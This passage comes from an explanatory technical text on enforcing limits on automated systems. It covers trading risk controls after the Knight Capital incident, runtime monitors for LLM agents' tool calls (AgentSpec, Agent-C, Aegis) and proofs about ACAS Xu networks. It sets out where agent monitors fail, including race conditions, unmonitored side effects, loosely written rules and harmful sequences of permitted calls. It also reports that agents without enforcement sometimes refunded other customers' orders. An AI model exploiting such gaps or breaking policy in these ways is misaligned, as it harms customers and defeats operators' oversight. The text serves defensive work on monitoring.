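| Shares per parent order | The size of the parent order | No shares beyond the customers' orders | None from excess orders |

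These estimates are probably too high for the first four limits, because Knight's own trading pushed prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. A smaller position would have moved prices less and cost less to sell.

The rate limit helps least. It slows the loss, but the total keeps rising until someone stops the router. The limit also has to be high enough for normal trading, and SMARS usually handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. A limit of 2,000 orders a second might not have blocked any orders that day if the rate stayed near its average.

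A position limit blocks new orders once exposure reaches a fixed amount, however fast the router sends them. To get this protection, Knight would only have had to connect its $2 million limit to the router, although blocking orders at that level might have interrupted other business that used the same account. A position limit doesn't strictly cap the loss, because the shares can change in value after the monitor blocks further orders. A firm can lose at most the full value of the shares it holds, but its possible loss on shares it has sold short has no maximum.

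The last limit in the table is the most precise, and nobody has to guess its threshold. Let Q be the size of a parent order, E the shares already traded for it and O the shares in child orders still open. The monitor forwards a new child order for n shares only if E + O + n ≤ Q. For a parent order of 1,000 shares with 700 traded and 200 open, it would forward a child order for 100 shares but refuse one for 101.

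Power Peg once contained a simpler version of this check, but Knight accidentally disabled it when rearranging the code. On the day of the incident, another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were full but didn't pass this information to SMARS. The check therefore needs to run outside the router, with its own record of the parent orders and the trades that venues report.

People would have reacted too slowly to replace an automatic block. At the average rate, there would already have been about 7,400 executions and $850,000 in losses by the time an alert went out at five seconds. Each further minute would have added about $10 million in losses. A kill function would have cancelled open orders but could not have reversed completed trades.

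### Counting what reaches the market

Knight's controls failed mainly because they came too early in the order path. A check on incoming orders cannot catch orders that a later component creates, so the limit has to come after the last component that can create or multiply orders. The SEC likewise criticised Knight for having no adequate control immediately before SMARS sent its orders to the market.

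The limit also has to apply to the combined orders from all routes. If each of the eight SMARS servers had enforced its own limit of 100 orders a second, the router as a whole could have sent 800. Removing the new code from the other seven servers would then have raised the maximum rate of faulty orders, whereas a shared counter would have kept it at 100 a second.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms that failed to count a customer's messages across all connections and venues together. Other firms exempted certain types of order from their price checks or set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business. The first two are failures of complete mediation, because the checks miss some orders. In the third, the monitor may work perfectly and still allow far more trading than the firm can afford.

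### What a throttle can cost

A limit can block an order that would have reduced the firm's risk. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of shares and plans to sell stock-index futures immediately as a hedge, so that a gain on the futures will offset a loss on the shares if the market falls. If buying the shares used the last permit in a token bucket, the monitor blocks the hedge and the firm carries the full risk until another permit is added. At one permit a second the delay is short, but after an execution throttle has shut the system down, the firm has to wait for a member of staff to restart it.

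Message limits can cause similar trouble because they count cancellations. A firm that has used up its allowance can't cancel an order whose price is out of date. Its kill function could also fail if the cancellations it sends pass through the same limiter. A separate allowance for cancellations would avoid both problems.

A position limit can allow orders that reduce risk if it checks buy and sell orders separately. Let p be the current position in one stock, negative if the firm has sold short, and let B and S be the numbers of shares in open buy and sell orders. With a limit of L shares in either direction, the monitor accepts a new buy order for n shares only if p + B + n ≤ L, and a new sell order only if p − S − n ≥ −L. The position then stays between −L and L no matter which open orders trade. If the limit is 10,000 shares and the firm holds 9,500 with no open orders, the monitor rejects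 an order to buy another 1,000 but accepts an order to sell all 9,500.

This doesn't help with the futures, because they are a different instrument and selling them opens a new position. To classify that trade as a hedge, the monitor would need a model of how the share and futures prices move together. Its guarantee would then depend on that model as well as the order count.

Regulators expect firms to override their limits occasionally. The EU regulation lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. FINRA describes "soft" blocks, which staff can release after a review, and temporary increases in credit limits. It reports that some brokers raised limits during the day without adequate approval procedures, or failed to make sure that temporary increases were reversed, so the monitor kept enforcing the higher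 limit. FINRA doesn't estimate how often the controls block sound orders or what the delays cost.

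## Rules on tool calls and the records they change

A monitor in front of a trading system can work mostly from the orders themselves and a few running totals. A monitor in front of an online shop's refund tool also needs information about who placed an order and whether the shop has already refunded it. It can read this from the shop's records without analysing the agent's policy, but its guarantee then depends on those records being correct when the agent acts.

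### State outside the model

The monitor can read the tool's name and arguments in each call, such as an order number, an amount and a payment method. It can also store the results of earlier calls, including whether the customer has logged in. If it has read access to the shop's systems, it can look up files and database rows, such as the row listing an order's owner, price and status.

Some of this information is more reliable than the rest. The model writes the arguments, so an argument that reads "identity confirmed" isn't proof that anyone confirmed the identity. The login result comes from the login tool and the order status comes from the database, so the agent can't fake either unless it can write to those systems.

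*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, on which Chen and colleagues tested BA-Agent. In the retail tasks, the shop's policy requires the agent to find the customer's account by email address, or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. The agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending" and accept a return only if it is "delivered". Accepting a return changes the status to "return requested", so a monitor that checks for "delivered" also prevents a second return of the same order.

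The policy also requires the customer's explicit agreement before the agent changes the database. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record this agreement. A monitor can check that the agent made the call, but the call is only the agent's report that the customer agreed. For stronger evidence, the shop would have to ask the customer directly, for example with a confirmation button that the agent can't press.

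### The refund rule as an automaton

Take the rule "issue a refund only after identity is confirmed and only once per order". A monitor can enforce it with a security automaton that has three states for each order:

- Unconfirmed: the order's owner has not logged in, and the shop has not refunded the order.
- Confirmed: the owner has logged in, and the shop has not refunded the order.
- Refunded: the monitor has forwarded a refund for the order, in this conversation or an earlier one.

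When a conversation starts, the monitor reads the database. The automaton starts in Refunded if the database contains a refund for the order, and otherwise in Unconfirmed. A login moves it from Unconfirmed to Confirmed if the customer number that the login tool returns matches the order's owner in the database. Only Confirmed has a transition for a refund request, and that transition leads to Refunded.

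Suppose Ana placed order 501 and Ben placed order 502. Ana contacts the shop, and the agent makes these calls:

| Step | Call | State of order 501 afterward | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund order 501 | Unconfirmed | Refuse, because nobody has logged in |
| 2 | Log in with a misspelled email address, which returns an error | Unconfirmed | Allow |
| 3 | Log in with the correct address, which returns Ana's customer number | Confirmed | Allow |
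| 4 | Refund order 502 | Confirmed | Refuse, because order 502 belongs to Ben and is still Unconfirmed |
| 5 | Refund order 501 | Refunded | Record the refund, then forward it |
| 6 | Refund order 501 | Refunded | Refuse, because Refunded has no transition for a refund |

At step 5, the monitor records the refund before forwarding it, for the same reason that the email counter goes up before each email leaves. If the payment service confirms that it rejected the refund, the monitor can return the order to Confirmed. If no reply arrives, the order stays in Refunded until someone checks the payment service's records.

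The database matters most when Ana comes back the next day, because the new conversation has an empty trace. A monitor that relied only on the trace would start order 501 in Unconfirmed and allow a second refund once she logged in.

The automaton allows at most one refund per order whatever the model does, provided that every refund passes through the monitor and the records are correct. It can't strengthen the identity check, which in τ-bench anyone who knows a customer's email address can pass.

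### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules on agents' actions, which they first posted in March 2025. An AgentSpec rule has three main parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to take a certain action, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task.
- The predicates are yes-or-no tests on the user's request and the run so far. The rule applies only if all of them are true.
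- The enforcement action stops the agent, asks the user, carries out a predefined action, or has the model reconsider.

In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the enforcement action is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through, while one to a new colleague, also named Bob, waits for approval. Programmers write the predicates as ordinary Python functions. Stopping the agent gives a predictable result, but if the model is asked to reconsider, the outcome depends on the model again.

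Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. For code agents, they used 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. They report a figure of over 90%, which matches the detailed results only if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Acting as the user, the researchers then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

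The tests on household robots included both hazardous and safe tasks. Without the rules, the robot agent completed between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks in each of the ten categories. With the rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by letting the robot pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants.

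The researchers tested driving in eight scenarios where the Apollo driving software had broken a traffic rule or got stuck. With rules adapted from earlier research, the vehicle complied in every run. Most of AgentSpec's rules for the other agents block an action, but driving rules can change settings such as the following distance. Driving rules also depend on physical state, such as position and speed.

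The checks were fast. Evaluating the predicates took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code agents, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for robots, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. These times don't include waiting for a user or a second answer from the model.

### Rules written by a model

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. For the code and robot agents, they gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest. For driving, they gave it no example scenarios.

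| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flagged 79% of the programs the agent tried to run | Stopped 87% of risky code |
| Household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Precision 96%, recall 71% |
| Driving | Prevented violations in all eight scenarios | Prevented violations in five of eight scenarios |

The two figures for code aren't directly comparable, because the hand-written rules' 79% includes programs that turned out not to be risky. For robots, Wang and colleagues describe the 96% both as precision (the share of stopped cases that were hazardous) and as the share of hazardous cases that the rules stopped. The second quantity is usually called recall, which they report as 71%. If the 71% is correct, the generated rules missed 29% of hazardous cases.

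The monitor applies an installed rule the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Rules from the two sources differ in how well they match what their owner wanted.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

An agent may retry a call that has been refused. Kamath and colleagues try to avoid this with Agent-C, which checks each call before it is sent and has the model write another if the call would break a rule.

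Agent-C's rules can refer to earlier calls and to the current state of the tools. For example, before the agent reads an order's details, an earlier identity check must have returned a customer, that customer must own the order, and the order must exist. The developers of each tool supply read-only functions that look up facts such as the owner. Agent-C handles each call in four steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
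2. Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules need for this call.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules with this call added.
4. If the solver finds that it could, Agent-C passes the call to the tool. Otherwise, it discards the call and has the model try again.

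After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message instead of a call. The model can read the message and try something else, such as logging the customer in first.

If the model's weights are available, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the output and choose different tokens. With a commercial model that doesn't expose its token probabilities, it has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and both kept the agent within the rules on every retail task. With backtracking, the agent completed 42% of these tasks and discarded an average of 18 output tokens per model invocation. With repeated prompting, it completed 37% and discarded an average of 257.

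### What Agent-C guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules so far, it will still satisfy them after any call that Agent-C allows. Every run that ends normally has therefore complied with the rules throughout.

The guarantee doesn't cover runs that end in an error. One of the paper's rules requires the agent to close every file it opens. If the model tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C records that the run ended in an error but can't force the model to close the file.

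The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' state and that all parts of the system read the same state. The guarantee also requires complete mediation and correct results from the read-only functions.

The tests covered 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the table below, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking the policy.

| Model and domain | Compliance without enforcement | Success without enforcement | Success with Agent-C |
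|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |

With Agent-C, compliance was 100% in every row, which follows from the proof if the evaluation used the same rules. The success rates are more informative because the proof does not cover them. They rose in all six rows, most for the weaker model, but every agent still failed more than half of the airline tasks.

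Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against the written policy. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had 84% compliance and 37% success, and DynaGuard had 77% compliance and 10% success. AgentSpec succeeded on 39% of airline tasks, compared with 36% for Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's compliance figures depend partly on how well they translated the policy.

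In another 34 tasks, a simulated customer asked for something the policy forbids, such as a refund for someone else's order. Without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request in five of the 17 retail tasks and two of the 17 airline tasks. No agent did so with Agent-C.

Agent-C's checks increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Aegis and the cost of scanning every call

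Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a simpler check that adds much less delay. Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns of suspicious content, such as database commands hidden in a search term. It then applies the operator's own policies and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. If the arguments contain too much nested text to extract, Aegis treats the call as suspicious.

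Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test set but flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used the word OR, which also appears in a common type of attack.

These test sets are small. Even if the 500 harmless calls were a random sample of normal use, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Yuan and colleagues based the attacks on published techniques rather than sampling them at random, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

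### When a record changes after the check

Suppose the monitor reads the record for order 501 and finds no refund. Before it forwards the agent's request, a staff member refunds the order by hand. The monitor then forwards the request, and Ana gets her money back twice. The check was correct when the monitor made it, but the record changed before the agent's refund took effect.

Agent-C's proof excludes this case by assuming that no other process changes the state. A shop with human staff or several agents can't rely on that assumption. Long delays increase the risk. An automatic check may take a few milliseconds, but a call that waits five minutes for human approval can easily be out of date by the time it runs.

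The remedy is an atomic transaction, which works like the locked update of a shared budget. The monitor runs a database update that marks order 501 as refunded only if it isn't marked already. If the update changes one row, the monitor forwards the refund; otherwise, it refuses.

This works only if the staff's software uses the same mark. If a call needs human approval, the transaction should run after the approval, immediately before the refund. If the payment service's reply is lost, it is still unknown whether the refund went through.

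### Effects outside the monitor's view

A rule that covers only one refund tool, such as the one for returns, may miss other ways of paying money back. Under the τ-bench retail policy, cancelling a pending order refunds the full price, changing the payment method refunds the original payment, and exchanging an item for a cheaper one can refund the difference.

Programs written by the agent are harder to check. AgentSpec's rules for code agents examine the program's source code before it runs. One suggested predicate detects file deletion by looking for the command "rm", but a program can delete files without it. Similarly, Aegis doesn't cover tool calls made outside the software it monitors.

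An operator can often solve the problem by moving the check closer to the effect and using an authoritative read, which takes the state from the system that determines it rather than from a copy or the agent's own account. For refunds, that system might be the payment service's ledger, which records every repayment, whichever tool caused it. For files, the monitor can inspect the changes themselves, as in the system by Sistla and colleagues.

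If an effect leaves no record that the monitor can read in time, a better rule won't help. The operator has to either remove the agent's means of causing that effect or accept that the limit doesn't cover it.

### Rules that mistranslate the intention

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the shop's policy. One rule controls a tool that displays a customer's personal details. The hand-written version requires an earlier identity check for the same customer whose details are requested. The generated version requires only that some identity check has succeeded. If Ana logged in and asked for Ben's details, the generated rule would therefore not block the call, although the policy requires the agent to refuse requests about other customers.

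Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. In their tests with Qwen3-8B on ordinary retail tasks, the generated and hand-written rules both gave 100% compliance and 42% success. Customers in these tasks have little reason to request someone else's details, so the tests were unlikely to reveal the missing condition.

People make similar mistakes. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The hand-written condition in the paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it would accept a gift card that belongs to another customer or doesn't exist.

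Some of o1's AgentSpec rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule limited the vehicle to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. A rule on deleting sensitive files covered only the files named in its examples. Another banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a houseplant.

The main remedy is for someone who knows the policy to review each rule and test it on short traces that it should accept or reject. A single trace in which a user logs in as Ana and then requests Ben's details would have been enough to reveal the problem with the customer-details rule. Reading the rules is less reliable, since Kamath and colleagues printed both versions in the same appendix and still missed the difference.

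### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

Filling a mug with water, carrying it and pouring it out are all normal actions for a household robot, but together they can destroy a laptop. A rule that applies to each action regardless of context must either allow the damage or forbid ordinary tasks.

The same can happen with refunds. Suppose a shop allows partial refunds and its only rule is that no refund may exceed the price of the order. An agent could then issue two refunds of $60 on a $100 order. Each complies with the rule, but together they exceed the price by $20.

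A history-dependent rule prevents an order's total refunds from exceeding its price. It applies the spending-cap test to each order, with the price as the cap and a running total that includes refunds already paid or pending. After the first refund of $60, the monitor refuses another $60 but would allow $40.

Other combinations depend on the order of the calls instead of a total. Agent-C's language can forbid a sequence, such as reading a customer's payment details and then sending an email to an outside address. AgentSpec's predicates can also check earlier steps in a run. Aegis's content patterns apply to one call at a time, so they can't detect a harmful sequence of calls that each look harmless.

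The monitor also needs the complete history. If one agent reads the payment details and another sends the email, two monitors with separate traces will allow both calls. Keeping the history in a shared database solves this, but only for combinations that someone has thought of and written a rule against.

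## A static proof for aircraft collision-avoidance networks

If a monitor blocks a drone's instruction to turn, the drone keeps flying towards the other aircraft, whereas blocking a refund leaves everything as it was. Engineers therefore want to know before the first flight how a collision-avoidance system will respond in every situation.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes sensor data about the drone and another aircraft, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees. An early version looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. Developers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together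 they need less than 3 megabytes.

Testing cannot cover every input to these networks because the inputs vary continuously. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that even this is not enough to rule out faulty behaviour. They instead proved several properties of the networks. Researchers still use the same networks to compare verifiers.

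### Inside one of the networks

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network produces a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

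The network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and its scores. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. It then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active if z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs zero.

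If every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard algorithms can solve linear constraints quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier can't try them all.

### From a property to a constraint problem

A verifier proves a property by searching for a counterexample. To check the property "if the intruder is close and directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict", the verifier combines three sets of constraints: the inputs describe a close intruder directly ahead, every unit follows its equation, and clear of conflict has the lowest score. If no numbers satisfy all the constraints, the property holds for every input in the chosen range. Any numbers that satisfy them all describe a situation in which the network gives the forbidden advisory.

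A small network from Katz and colleagues is simple enough to verify by hand. Its equations use one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. A quick method is to bound each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it allows for both units reaching 1 together, which no x can cause.

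The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem according to which units are active:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible values of x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0, on the boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0, on the boundary | 0 | 0 |

The output stays below 1.5 in every case, so the property holds. If the engineer had asked for y to stay below 0.5, the first case would have given a counterexample, such as x = 0.75.

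A verifier that only computes bounds is sound but incomplete. It never accepts a false property, but it fails to prove some true ones, as in this example before the split. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers are usually incomplete so that they can handle large networks.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the splits

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows them to violate the ReLU function temporarily while it searches for a solution.

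Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the small network by asking whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and makes these repairs:

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. Unit 1 now has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5 as well. Unit 2 then has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is correct.

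All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, it split a unit only after repairing it five times. It also kept tightening the bounds on each unit, because a unit needs no split if its input must be positive or must be negative. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds often determined the sign of the input to every other unit.

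General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple problems on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. The best solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### Properties proved and refuted in 2017

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties. The times in the table are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

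| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict (two properties) | 42 each | Both hold on all 42 | 11 hours |
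| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | None recorded |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
| Three other properties about consistent advice in one region | 1 each | All hold | 83 hours |

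The 166 answers took about ten days of computing. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues reported that this behaviour was acceptable. The failure after a weak left was a real error. It confirmed a difference between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

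### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. You can easily check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be hard. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three conditions with "or". The translation has four steps:

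1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
3. The clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)). This equals 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 otherwise.
4. The output adds up the values of all n clauses.

The output reaches n exactly when every clause is true, so a verifier that could decide whether the network can output n would also solve 3-SAT.

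A network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so the proof has to restrict them to 0 and 1, or to values very close to those. The formula printed in the paper doesn't do this, because it also accepts 0.5. A small change repairs the proof by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero for every input x. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify, and the ACAS Xu networks have become easy.

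### How far verifiers had come by 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 tools on 3,618 problems. Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The ACAS Xu set has grown to 186 problems because it now includes the first four properties on all 45 networks. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since most tools use graphics processors.

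The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for the whole network and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, uses similar bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, which indicates how much splitting contributes.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | Settled all 186 problems |
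| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of an image | Proved all 18 properties |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of five numbers | Settled 20 of 21 problems |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to each pixel value | Proved 123 of 200 properties |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image | Refuted 36 of 45 properties and proved none |

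A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but each proof about it covers only small changes to a single picture, while an ACAS Xu proof can cover a range of distances, angles and speeds.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain nonlinear functions other than ReLU. The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers. The developers removed the easiest problems from the set, so the 123 proofs understate what the winner can do with such networks. They also removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false claim of proof. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 properties, but it gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

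The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, compared with eleven a year later.

Proofs about language models have so far covered only parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention (the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others) in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The bounds apply only to inputs very close to a handful of samples, and they don't limit what the model writes.

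### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers use exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded ones. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is 0.6 in any order. In the usual 64-bit format, adding the first two numbers first gives slightly more than 0.6, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A proof in exact arithmetic that the sum never exceeds 0.6 would therefore not hold on a computer that adds the first two numbers first. In a collision-avoidance network, an equally small difference could change which of two nearly equal scores is lowest.

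Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee they are correct.

Rounding error was still an issue in 2026. Ladner and colleagues recomputed the output for each claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample didn't count against another tool that claimed a proof. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to the same problem and both score. An engineer can avoid this by proving a stricter property, with a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, also account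 for rounding in their own calculations.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. The competition penalised one well-established tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, 86 of them on a single set of sentence classifiers. The winner had one such penalty, and second-place Vibecheck had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that other software can check, so that users won't have to trust the verifier.

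### From one advisory to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but a drone avoids a collision by following a series of them. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and the system issues an advisory every second, alternating between weak left and weak right. Every advisory satisfies the property that the system never advises "clear of conflict", but each pair of turns returns the drone to its original heading, so it flies almost straight at the intruder.

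Separate proofs about the 45 networks don't rule out this pattern, because the previous advisory determines which network runs next, and the left and right turns therefore come from different networks. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that a drone following the advisories avoids collisions.

A proof about the whole flight also needs a model of how the drone and the intruder move. One method starts with a set of possible positions, computes a set that contains every position reachable in the next step, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered. The sets usually include some positions the system cannot reach, and this excess can accumulate until a set overlaps the unsafe region even though the real system would not enter it. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, keep the period short by repeating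 the calculation every 0.2 seconds while a simulated robot drives.

Another method is to prove an invariant, in this case that the system never leaves a chosen set of safe states, however long it runs. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, for control tasks described by two to six numbers. The winner proved six of the invariants and refuted the other six.

These proofs depend on the model of motion. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, warn that a model used for verification before deployment may not describe the real system well enough. In another set of competition problems, the model is a small neural network trained to approximate the motion of a four-rotor drone. A proof about that network applies to the real drone only to the extent that the network is accurate. Such a model might not cover wind, a faulty sensor or an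 intruder that turns unexpectedly.

### What a monitor cannot provide

The main advantage of a static proof is that it can find errors before deployment. Katz and colleagues found the error after a weak-left advisory while the network was still a prototype that the developers could retrain. A monitor could have detected it only when a drone encountered that situation. A proof also covers rare situations that might not occur in years of operation, if the model includes them.

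If a network is proven to have a property, no monitor has to interrupt it to enforce that property. This avoids false refusals and the need to replace a blocked advisory during an encounter.

Some static methods can also prove that a system eventually reaches a goal, which a monitor cannot establish by blocking actions. A common method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that measures how far the system is from its target state. Suppose engineers prove that V falls by at least 0.5 in every step while it is between 1 and 10. A system that starts with V = 10 then reaches 1 or less within 18 steps, because (10 − 1) / 0.5 = 18. The competition's four-rotor drone problems concern this kind of stability. The winner settled all 80 of them, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, for a network of only 275 parameters.

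Other proofs compare a network's behaviour on different inputs. Katz and colleagues used two copies of a network side by side to test whether similar inputs always produce similar scores. This doubles the number of units, and in 2017 it worked only on small networks. By 2026, one set of competition problems included networks used in databases and video streaming that must give a larger output for a larger input. The winner proved all 194 properties in that set, though some concern prediction errors instead. A monitor that receives one input at a time can't check such comparisons, just as it can't detect a leak from a single run.

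A monitor has the advantage of observing the current run. Lindemann and colleagues give an example in which a random system meets its requirement in half of all runs. Before a run starts, the best estimate of its chance of success is 50%. After the first 100 time steps, a monitor that predicts the rest of the run can give a more confident answer.

### Could a proof limit an agent's tool calls?

A proof that the mailing assistant's language model never requests a sixth email would have to hold for every text the model might receive.

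*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why the number of possible inputs is a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and observe its output has to try all of them. Verifiers that use the network's weights can treat many inputs together, but only if they have a compact description of the permitted inputs, such as a grammar. For ACAS Xu, the ranges of distance and speed provide that description. Nobody has a similar description of all the emails that might cause an assistant to send another email.

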